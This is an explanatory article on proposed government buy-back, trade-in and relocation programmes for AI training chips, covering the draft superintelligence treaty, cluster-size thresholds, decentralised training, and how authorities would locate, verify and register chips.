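# Buy-Back and Trade-In Programmes for AI Training Chips

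## What a chip buy-back would be and who has proposed one

A chip buy-back is a programme in which a government, or a body run by several governments, pays owners of specialised AI chips to give them up. In a trade-in, the owners receive other hardware or computing services instead of money. Both ideas come from proposals to slow or halt the development of more powerful AI systems while existing systems stay in use. No government appears to have adopted such a programme, and the most direct published statement of the idea is one paragraph long. But governments have run buy-backs for guns, old cars, broadcast spectrum and fishing vessels, and most of the evidence on how a chip programme might turn out comes from those.

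### Accelerators, training and inference

AI training chips are accelerators, processors suited to multiplying large tables of numbers, which makes up most of the arithmetic in AI. The best known is the H100 from the American company Nvidia. Google designs its own, the TPU. Writers also use the H100 as a unit of computing capacity, so a cluster of "1,000 H100-equivalents" has the capacity of a thousand H100s, whatever chips it contains.

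The AI model behind a chatbot is a set of billions of numbers called parameters. Training is the computation that sets them. The computer runs a batch of text through the model, measures how far off the predictions were, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with further batches for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, which leaves the parameters unchanged.

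The size of a training run is the number of elementary calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), it takes. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The timings in their paper imply that one H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, close to its rated peak. At that speed, a single H100 would need 4 × 10⁹ seconds, or roughly 127 years. Ten thousand could in principle finish in under five days, but real training runs well below peak speed and so takes longer.

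Each of those ten thousand chips processes its own share of the batch, or holds part of a model too big for one chip's memory, and the chips have to pool their results at every step before the next can begin. Large-scale training therefore depends on the interconnect, the fast links between chips. Inference relies on it less, because each user's request can be handled separately. A small group of chips can hold a copy of the model and serve some users while another group, in another city, serves the rest.

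Engineers have tried to train models on chips spread across many places, with modest results so far. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post in favour of chip controls, the largest successful run of this kind was about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model and still used AI accelerators. The post also cites an estimate that training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

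The sums involved are large and growing. According to *Building the Pause Button*, the campaign group PauseAI's case for controlling chips, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia A100s at $10,000 each, or $250 million of hardware for a model now several generations old. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that, if growth continued at the observed rate, the leading machine of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power. It identified power as the hardest requirement to meet, which may push companies to spread training over several sites. Each site would then be smaller but still conspicuous.

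People who want to limit AI development often turn to hardware because accelerators are expensive and specialised, a handful of companies make them, and a frontier training run needs thousands in one place or in a few well-connected ones. Published algorithms are harder to control because anyone can copy them. Scher and colleagues rely on these facts to make their whole agreement enforceable. Better algorithms can make a model more capable without more chips, which they acknowledge is the main weakness of limiting hardware, so their agreement also restricts some AI research. A buy-back without such restrictions would slow development only until better algorithms made up the difference.

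A second difficulty is that the same accelerators can be used both to train models and to run them for customers. An H100 that helped to train a model last month may be answering customers' questions today. If a government simply removes the chips, it removes existing services along with the training, and most proposals to limit development promise to keep those services. This has led to interest in arrangements that separate owning a chip from using it.

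### Four ways to pay an owner

Suppose a university laboratory has 64 H100s. Scher and colleagues price 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the laboratory's set would have cost around $2 million. The laboratory would also have four times as many chips as their agreement would allow outside a monitored facility, meaning a declared data centre where inspectors or instruments check for forbidden uses.

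With an **outright purchase**, the government pays the laboratory for all 64 chips and takes them away. It can then destroy them or install them in its own facility. If it destroys them, nobody can use them to train a model again, even if the law changes, or to run existing models.

Under a **purchase with lease-back**, the government buys the chips and rents them to the laboratory for permitted work such as inference. The researchers keep using the same machines, but the government, as owner, can end the lease if the laboratory breaks its terms, or decline to renew it. The government pays the full price upfront and recovers some of it as rent. It still needs inspectors, because the sale does not change what the chips can do.

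In an **exchange**, the laboratory hands over its H100s and receives either inference-only hardware or an allowance of computing time at an approved data centre. Inference-only hardware can run models but cannot train large ones at practical speed. An exchange suits an owner who wanted the computing more than the chips themselves. It works only if enough replacement hardware or computing time is available on the day of the exchange.

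Finally, the government might offer **payment for relocation**. The laboratory still owns its chips but ships them to a monitored facility and uses them over a network, and the government pays for the move or part of the running costs. This is probably the cheapest of the four options per chip, because nobody has to buy the hardware, but it leaves working chips with an owner who may want them back in full use as soon as the rules lapse.

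How much that last point matters depends on how long the restrictions would hold. If a treaty lasts for decades, inspecting chips works nearly as well as destroying them, and owners can keep earning money from them, but if it collapses after three years, the chips can return to training within days of the inspectors leaving. The published proposals differ on how long the restrictions would hold.

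### The paragraph in the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long argued that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Their November 2025 paper contains the full text of a proposed treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban the largest training runs and require owners of all but the smallest clusters to have them monitored. They expect the ban to last until someone can build AI much smarter than humans safely, which could take decades.

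An appendix on how authorities would find and gather the chips covers mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, sting operations and "Storage and Compensation Programs". Under these programmes, governments may compensate people and organisations that voluntarily consolidate their chips. Governments can buy the chips and place them in monitored clusters, or owners can keep control of their chips and house them in a monitored facility. Incentives such as subsidised electricity could help. Governments may also buy broken chips at a reduced price to certify their destruction and stop anyone from repairing them for use outside the system.

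The paragraph covers two of the four arrangements, purchase and paid relocation, and omits exchange for other hardware. It does not name lease-back either, but a government that bought chips "for placement" in a working cluster would have to let somebody use them, and the former owner is an obvious candidate. The provision for broken chips is the most carefully reasoned part. A scheme that paid only for working hardware would leave repairable accelerators in cupboards and repair shops, where smugglers could collect them.

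Scher and colleagues also rate how useful each method would be for bringing in clusters of different sizes. They rate storage and compensation as very useful for clusters of about 16 and 100 H100-equivalents and somewhat useful at 1,000, but give it no rating for the domestic round-up at 10,000 and above. Yet they also write that these programmes could account for a large fraction of the domestic effort. Both can be true because most clusters are small, while a few very large data centres hold the great majority of the chips. Compensation would therefore reach many owners but comparatively little computing power.

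The plan treats large owners differently. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can usually stay where it is, once its operator has fitted the necessary security and monitoring equipment. The company keeps its chips and may use them for inference, but it loses the right to train large models on them. For a company that bought the chips for that purpose, this could remove most of their value. The plan's compensation paragraph does not cover that loss, and whether a government would owe anything for it depends on each country's compensation law.

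The paragraph also does not set a price, a budget or a date for valuing the chips, or specify who would pay. Its offer is an incentive to come forward early, but other parts of the agreement rely on compulsion. The treaty's governing council could require a country that broke the rules to give up AI hardware. A country that withdrew would have to send its covered clusters abroad to a recipient the council approved, or permanently disable them. The articles on violations and withdrawal do not provide for payment.

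### Dismantling the chips or inspecting them

In April 2026, the AI researcher David Krueger went further and called on governments to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, through an international commitment whose parties could check on one another. His case rests on the small number of companies involved. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of the leading chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Krueger thinks that governments could shut these operations down fairly easily, and that consumers would lose little besides AI itself.

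Krueger suggested that governments buy out the companies concerned and also pay people who hand in chips that the authorities have not accounted for, perhaps well above the market price. People who hold undeclared chips know that the authorities may never find them, so an ordinary price would give them little reason to come forward. Krueger described the idea in only a sentence or two, without amounts or procedures. He accepts that his argument gets weaker with time, because each year adds more chips and spreads the knowledge of how to make them.

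The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group under Daniel Kokotajlo, would keep the chips. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, recommends what the American and Chinese governments should do. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, outlines the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then trace existing ones through customer records and the visible footprint of large data centres; the project estimates that they could find 98.5%. The chips they find all go to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which auditors from the other country may inspect. Existing companies continue to train and sell models there, below a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same pace.

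An owner gives up much less under this plan than under Krueger's, since the chips remain in commercial use. Alexander's outline therefore includes no purchase of chips and no exchange for private owners. It does include something like a trade-in for other countries, which would accept the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth those systems produce.

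Cost is one reason a government might prefer inspection to a buy-back. In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare, and that the first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars. The chips for the single 2030 machine in the projection above would cost at least twenty times as much. This comparison leaves out whatever companies would lose from the ceiling on capability.

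Plan A is less definite about how it would treat an American company that had to move its chips. Each country would regulate its own companies, so any payment would be a domestic decision. *Additional research for Plan A* lists US domestic governance among the subjects on which the scenario's authors are especially uncertain.

The stronger argument against leaving the chips in place is that an agreement may not last. Alexander himself expects that an agreement that drags on will probably collapse, and he cites the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement shared this worry but drew the opposite conclusion. The reader argued that governments should destroy a large part of the existing chips, and the factories too, and compensate the companies, because rebuilding would then take 10–20 years. Compensation would be expensive,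 but the reader guessed that Plan A would itself cause a stock-market fall 30–50% as large as full dismantling would.

One respondent classed this as a variant of Plan S, the scenario's option for a much longer pause, and thought it might be as good as Plan A or better. The respondent also objected that a secret project with 100,000 chips gains little advantage when there are many monitored data centres, but may gain a great deal when everybody else has handed in their chips. Each chip kept back would therefore become more valuable as a buy-back collected more of the others. The reader answered that spies would probably discover such a project. None of these figures is supported by a calculation, and the disagreement depends on how far one trusts governments to keep a treaty and detect cheating.

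### Where governments stand

In the United States, the bills closest to these proposals rely on prohibition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. It would outlaw superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty". The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The summary mentions no payment for hardware and no scheme for collecting it.

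An earlier Sanders bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), deals more directly with hardware. A draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes further laws. This would limit growth but leave chips in finished data centres running. A moratorium of this kind could accompany a buy-back of existing chips, since it makes little sense to pay for old chips while companies install new ones.

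Governments do buy accelerators, but for the opposite purpose, to gain computing power. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024), a university policy group, argued that a president could use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to buy AI chips, with priority over other customers, and build a public cloud from them. More recently, the Trump administration approved a $9 billion request for chips for the CIA and the National Security Agency, according to *U.S. Spy Agencies Experience $9 Billion AI Chip Reality Check*, a trade-press report. The request was driven by concern that the agencies would not have enough chips.

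## Which chips count as training-capable

A government that offers to buy training chips has to say which ones it will pay for, which is difficult because most accelerators can do both training and inference. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, counts the world's accelerators by processing speed, which it treats as most directly relevant to training but also as a strong proxy for inference. Training and inference differ more clearly in scale. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and can then run on a few.

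### What training needs beyond inference

Training a model takes more memory than running it. To run a model, chips must hold its parameters, which take one byte each in 8-bit form. To train it, they must also hold a gradient for every parameter, which gives the direction and size of the next correction. They must hold the optimiser state too, which is made up of running averages of past gradients and often a more exact copy of each parameter. A common training recipe needs about 16 bytes per parameter in all. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore takes 70 GB to run, which just fits in an H100's 80 GB, and about 1,120 GB to train, which fills 14 H100s before they store any intermediate results.

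Training also relies more on the interconnect. The chips ordinarily update one another several times per second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, a March 2025 article in the AI policy newsletter *Transformer*, so one slow or failed chip holds up the rest. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, explains that the traffic grows with the number of chips. It estimates that present technology could not efficiently complete a run above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months, because moving the data would take longer than the arithmetic.

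Training also requires enough numerical precision, because each correction to a parameter is tiny and is lost if the chip rounds too coarsely. Developers therefore train mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, while many finished models still work well at 4 bits. The usual measure of a chip's capacity does not reflect this difference. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent by a score that multiplies operations per second by the number of bits. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,978 trillion at 8 bits, and scores 15,824 either way. A chip that could perform only 4-bit operations, at 3,956 trillion per second, would get the same score but would be a poor choice for training.

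Designers of inference-only hardware can use these differences, but the differences do not clearly show which chips already on the market are training-capable. Inference also uses a lot of memory when many people hold long conversations with a model, and a very large model needs several linked chips just to run.

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve models' reasoning, weakens the distinction further. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the computer adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is inference. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), this step takes more chip time than adjusting the parameters. It can also use a version of the model that is two to five updates old, so the chips that do it can be connected by slow links. The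 company Prime Intellect spread one such run, INTELLECT-2, over more than 800 machines, and the part of the network that wrote attempts used four times as much computation as the part that updated the model. Chips that could only run models could have done 80% of the run's computation, so a buy-back that exempted them would leave most of the hardware for such a run in place.

### Rules by chip model, cluster size and interconnect

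The simplest rule is a list of chip models. Owners can check whether their chips are on it, the buyer can set a price for each model, and sales records show roughly how many chips to expect. But someone has to update the list with every new product, and manufacturers can design chips that fall just outside it. The list would also cover a researcher's single H100, even though that chip would need more than a century to train a model like DeepSeek-R1. And the list has no natural cutoff, because, as Scher and colleagues concede, no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips.

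The draft regulates clusters, which it defines as any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity that share a location, have fast links between them or work together on the same job. A standard server holds eight H100s, so it takes three in one building to make a covered cluster. The rule exempts most small owners and is based on how fast the chips could train a model, regardless of which company made them.

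Owners can easily get around a rule that counts chips by cluster, because they can change a cluster's size. Someone with 20 H100s could sell four or move them across town. The draft forbids splitting a cluster to escape the rule, but inspectors can enforce that only if they know what each owner had before the rule took effect. A buy-back based on cluster size would also have to specify whether the government pays for all 20 chips or only the four above the limit.

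The third option is to restrict interconnect. A government could buy just the switches and cables and leave the accelerators with their owners, who could still run models that fit on one server. Owners might buy new switches, though, so inspectors would have to return regularly. The 2025 paper *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes functions built into chips that could verify how a cluster is connected and limit how many accelerators can link up. These functions would mainly help with future chips.

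The US Commerce Department has already tried an interconnect test. Its export controls of October 2022 covered chips that combined high speed with fast links. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. The department dropped the test a year later. The episode suggests that a moderate reduction in link speed does little to prevent large-scale training, but it does not show what a much stricter limit would do.

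Governments could do without all three rules if they could tell from outside what a chip was computing. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reports that the tools for this are not ready. A treaty signed today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down until the tools were ready.

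### The limit of 16 H100s

Scher and colleagues' draft sets three thresholds for the size of a training run. Developers need approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. They may not give an existing model more than 10²³ FLOP of further training, or train a new one with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is meant to make it impractically slow to break these rules on undeclared chips.

The calculation assumes 8-bit arithmetic and chips that achieve half of their peak speed, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s then perform

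16 × 1.978 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

Dividing 10²² by this speed gives about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The same division gives the other times below.

| Threshold | 16 H100s | 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | 7.3 days | 1.2 days |
| 10²³ FLOP (ban on further training of existing models) | 73 days | 12 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (ban on training new models) | 2 years | 117 days |

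With a limit of 100 chips, somebody with about $3 million of hardware could finish a banned run in four months. With a limit of 16, the same run would take two years. A still lower limit would be safer but would affect more people, and Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find. They say the limit might have to fall to eight. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book arguing for a similar treaty, also suggests eight, on the grounds that a limit set too low only hampers some people's projects, while one set too high could kill everyone. Readers who think the risk is lower will give more weight to the lost projects.

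The middle row of the table looks like a weak point. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. A person with 16 undeclared H100s could reach the limit on further training for one of these models in ten weeks.

The draft's separate limit on memory makes this harder. A set of chips also counts as a covered cluster if its total memory exceeds 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 80 billion parameters. The best open models are much larger, with weights (stored parameters) that Barnett puts at around 1 TB. Sixteen H100s could therefore run such a model but could not retrain all of it by the usual method, though methods that adjust only a small part of it need less memory. The limit is also stricter for newer chips that have more memory for the same speed. Nvidia's H200 is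 as fast as an H100 but has 141 GB, so an owner could keep only nine.

The limit on links is meant to stop people from joining several small sets into a large one. If the connections between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, the draft treats the machines as one cluster. That is about 400 times a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, so households would not exceed it by accident, but it is slow for training. A full set of 16-bit corrections for a model with 70 billion parameters is 140 GB, which takes 45 seconds to send at 25 gigabits per second and more than five hours from a typical home. Chips that had to send this much after every batch would spend most of their time waiting.

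### Training on scattered chips

Researchers have found ways to avoid much of that waiting. In DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model separately for up to 500 steps. The sites then combine their changes and start again from the result. Epoch AI reports that this cuts the traffic 500-fold with only a small loss in performance. A 45-second exchange every 500 steps is a minor delay. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) continues this work at Google. Large companies have their own reasons to want such methods, including reusing older hardware and protecting against failures.

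The loss grows with the number of sites, and going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. Suppose someone tried to get round the draft agreement by setting up 64 sites with 16 H100s each, at a total cost of about $32 million. At full efficiency they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 11 days. If going from one site to eight and from eight to 64 each slowed the run by a factor of 1.5, they would need 2.25 times as long, or about 26 days. This is a rough estimate, and no one appears to have tested exactly this arrangement, but even a loss several times greater would leave the run feasible within months.

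Recent projects suggest that the estimate is plausible. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that volunteers trained over ordinary internet connections, in a project anyone could join. The model was competitive with models of similar size trained on centralised clusters, including some of Meta's LLaMA models, although differences in data and training methods make the comparison inexact. By the common recipe, its training state would take about 1,150 GB, just under the draft's memory limit. Epoch AI measured the network behind the project at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in December 2025. At that speed, the network would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 13 days.

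Epoch AI does not expect training over the internet to catch up with the leading companies this decade. The largest such runs it reviewed used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousand times less than the largest models of the time. Their compute had been growing 20-fold a year, against fivefold for the leading models, so the gap would close in five and a half years if both trends held. This is somewhat reassuring for a government worried about frontier models, but much less so for one that has set a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, because the largest internet runs were already within a factor of two of that threshold.

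The 64 sites would still be breaking the rules, because the draft treats chips that work on the same job as one cluster, however slow the links between them. The problem is finding the sites. Barnett suggests that governments could tighten the memory limit, then lower the permitted cluster size if that was not enough. Internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, though a competent group might disguise it. A tighter memory limit would work best against methods like DiLoCo, in which every site holds the whole model. Other researchers divide the model among machines, and one company, Pluralis, has trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters this way on a volunteer network.

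A developer can also divide a run among several cloud providers so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns of this practice, called "compute structuring" after the splitting of bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. The paper also cites a sceptic, Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governments could control it only by controlling all distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best.

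Mueller's objection is stronger against rules about clusters than against reducing the total number of chips, because the hypothetical evader above still needs 1,024 H100s. That is a tiny share of the world's stock, though. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, more than 15,000 for each one the evader needs. A buy-back that took only large clusters would leave the small sets from which someone could assemble such a network, which is a reason to offer money even to owners whom the 16-chip limit does not affect.

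Large companies can also spread training across multiple sites, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes from community projects. This makes little difference to eligibility. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, and each site would exceed any proposed limit.

### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

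Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. The table applies this rate to a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today. The last column gives the cluster limit that would keep the training time at two years.

| Years from now | FLOP for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s | Limit needed, in H100s |
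|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2 years | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 244 days | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days | 0.2 |

After three years, a single H100 would be over the limit. Starting with a limit of eight instead of 16 would make up for less than eight months of progress.

Threefold a year is the low end of the estimates Barnett collects, which run up to 60-fold. At 60-fold, the two-year run would take 12 days after one year. Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

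How soon this becomes dangerous depends on how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues do not expect models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to be dangerous with the algorithms of 2025, so training those more quickly would not matter much. The largest models of 2025 took up to roughly 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, going by Epoch AI's comparison with internet training. If the compute needed to match them fell threefold a year, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little under six years. At 60-fold a year, it would take about 19 months.

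If the draft agreement's restrictions on research worked, the limit could stay at 16 for a long time. If they failed, the government would have to widen its buy-back repeatedly, first to owners of six chips and then to owners of two, and find money for chips it had earlier told people they could keep. The government might do better to announce from the start that the limit will fall, so that small owners can decide when to sell.

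### Gaming cards, laptops and phones

Gaming cards are the hardest consumer devices to classify. The best have between a tenth and a third of an H100's processing speed, and Nvidia also sells desktop cards specifically for AI work. By speed alone, 48 to 160 gaming cards would amount to 16 H100-equivalents. Few households own that many, but a large gaming café might, and the draft counts chips that share a building even if nobody has ever used them for AI. The draft also includes hardware designed for other purposes if people can effectively repurpose it for AI, and leaves the exact definition to a technical annex. A café would probably need an exemption, which would have to exclude people who bought gaming cards in bulk to train models.

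Laptops and phones are much weaker, and they mostly connect through home or mobile networks. Plan A estimates that one frontier run would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, and Astral Codex Ten concludes that a government might conceivably enlist that many devices but could not do so in secret. This seems right for a frontier model, but smaller runs need far fewer machines. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak, and Epoch AI calculates that a network of that speed could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is 20 times the threshold for the draft agreement's ban. Training is harder to divide among strangers' computers than protein simulation is, so a volunteer network would complete less training than this calculation suggests. A project that recruited volunteers on this scale would also be hard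 to hide.

Algorithmic progress also lowers the estimate for phones and computers. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the share of devices needed would fall from 5–10% to 0.2–0.4% after three years. Scher and colleagues expect ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithmic research continued. They doubt that governments could monitor people's computers and think it would be wrong to try.

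Plan A would leave existing laptops and phones alone and restrict new ones if necessary. At current growth rates, the total computing power of consumer devices would double by the mid-2030s. If production seemed likely to reach about twice the current level, governments could cap the number of ordinary consumer chips and let manufacturers trade permits, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. Redesigned chips would need no cap. Existing devices would remain usable for training until their owners replaced them.

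## Finding, collecting and destroying the chips

Once a government decides which chips it will pay for, it has to find them, check that they are genuine and track each one until it is reinstalled or destroyed. Scher and colleagues set out the most detailed plan for this in an appendix to their draft agreement. The work would take two years and begin with the largest clusters.

### The timetable

On Day 1, every owner of a covered cluster would have to report it to the national authorities. Officials and foreign inspectors would go straight to the data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, partly to stop anyone from removing chips. The authorities would have all clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring by Day 10 and all those above 100 by Day 100. They would have until Year 2 to find the remaining clusters, down to the limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

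Large clusters come first because they can break the training limits soonest. A banned run that would take two years on 16 H100s would take 117 days on 100, 12 days on 1,000 and little more than one day on 10,000. The deadlines are close to these figures, so someone who started a run on exactly 1,000 chips on Day 1 would not quite finish before the inspectors came. An owner of 900 chips could finish in 13 days, well before the Day 100 deadline for that size. Governments could narrow this gap by using more size bands, but they would then need more inspectors in the first weeks.

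The treaty text is stricter than the appendix. Article V gives each country 120 days to locate, inventory and consolidate every covered cluster, so a country that took two years to deal with the smallest clusters would breach the treaty. The notes to another version of the treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, suggest a slower start, with ten days for clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 for those above 10,000. Any staged plan gives states more opportunities to hide chips.

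Both timetables depend on preparation. Scher and colleagues expect governments to be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect, and to have receiving sites and trained staff ready. They also rate 11 ways of finding and gathering chips. The table shows how useful they think each is for a government working in its own country, by cluster size in H100-equivalents. A dash means they give no rating.

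| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deadline* | *Day 1* | *Day 1* | *Day 10* | *Day 100* | *Year 2* |
| Mandatory reporting | Very | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Sales and supply records | Very | Very | Very | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Inspections | Very | Very | Very | Very | Somewhat |
| Storage and compensation | – | – | Somewhat | Very | Very |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very | Very | Somewhat | – | – |
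| Electricity monitoring | Somewhat | Somewhat | – | – | – |
| Informants and interviews | Very | Very | Very | Very | Somewhat |
| Tracking by firmware | – | – | – | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Sting operations | – | – | – | Very | Very |
| Black-market monitoring | – | – | Somewhat | Very | Very |
| Whistleblower programmes | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |

Some ratings change when one country is checking on another. Sting operations are excluded because they would raise sovereignty problems, while whistleblowers become very useful at every size. Compensation is rated somewhat useful at every size, probably because the buyer could share its inventory with foreign inspectors.

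### Why payment matters most for small clusters

Concentrated ownership may explain why compensation gets no domestic rating for the largest clusters. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, equal to some 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

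The US government could reach the owners of most of the world's AI chips by contacting five companies. It already knows who these companies are, so it could find their chips without offering them money.

Small owners are harder to identify. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI could match about 78% of a world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to a named company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Payment could give owners a reason to come forward when the authorities would struggle to find them.

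A buyer might also know who owns a chip but not where it is. Companies often build data centres abroad. Epoch AI's survey of data centres had located only 15% of the 20.2 million, though it covered only large sites and used only public sources. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that some chips belong partly to outside investors or serve as collateral for loans. A buyer would therefore also have to check that the seller was free to sell them.

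Smaller sites are harder to see, too. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searches satellite images for data centres. In its test sample, it found every site above 10 megawatts and none below.

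These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone were, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking the chips through their supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres.

### From declaration to inventory

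The university laboratory with the 64 H100s would first declare to the national authority the location, type and number of its chips, their serial numbers and the links between them. The authority would enter these details in a register, send it to the Coalition Technical Body, which runs the agreement's inspections, and update it at least every 90 days. The obvious risk is that an owner declares too few chips or none.

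The authority would next compare the declaration with sales records from chipmakers and from server builders such as Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro. About half of the sales should be quick to check, because four or five customers account for roughly half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. Much of the rest is harder to trace. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a few large distributors that supply many small resellers around the world. The paper considers it unfeasible to follow every chip through this network, and it rates the effectiveness of checks on export documents as low because people can forge papers and hide behind shell companies.

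Sales records also show what an owner bought, which may differ from what the owner has now. If the records show 72 H100s and the inspector finds 64, the laboratory has to show what happened to the other eight. The gap can be much larger. According to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's own checks of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equal to only about 86,000. The comparison does not show where the other 50,000 or so went.

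An inspector would then visit. In the procedure Avellar and Grunewald propose for exported chips, the owner sends an inventory and a plan of the racks in advance. The inspector checks the serial numbers of a random sample, photographs the equipment and files a report. If one server in 20 were fake, checking 59 at random would give the inspector a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. If one in 100 were fake, the same chance would require about 300 checks.

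Serial numbers alone are weak evidence, as a recent criminal case suggests. In March 2026, US prosecutors announced charges over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to China, and arrested a co-founder of Supermicro. Avellar and Grunewald report that, according to the indictment, the defendants put non-working replicas with copied labels in place of servers that had already left for China, and one of them posed as a law-firm assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking visitors' and staff members' credentials and testing that equipment works. A still stronger test is to switch a chip on and verify its identity using the secret key built into it.

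A buy-back would need this test even more than an export inspection does, because every replica that passed would earn its maker the price of a real chip. The buyer could also test every chip instead of a sample, since it would handle all of them.

After the test, an official would enter each chip in a permanent registry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares a registry that would follow each chip from the factory to its destruction with the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium and plutonium. For a buy-back, the entry should also record the payment, so that nobody can sell the same chip twice. If a chip moves without a new entry, it is as hard to find as one that nobody declared.

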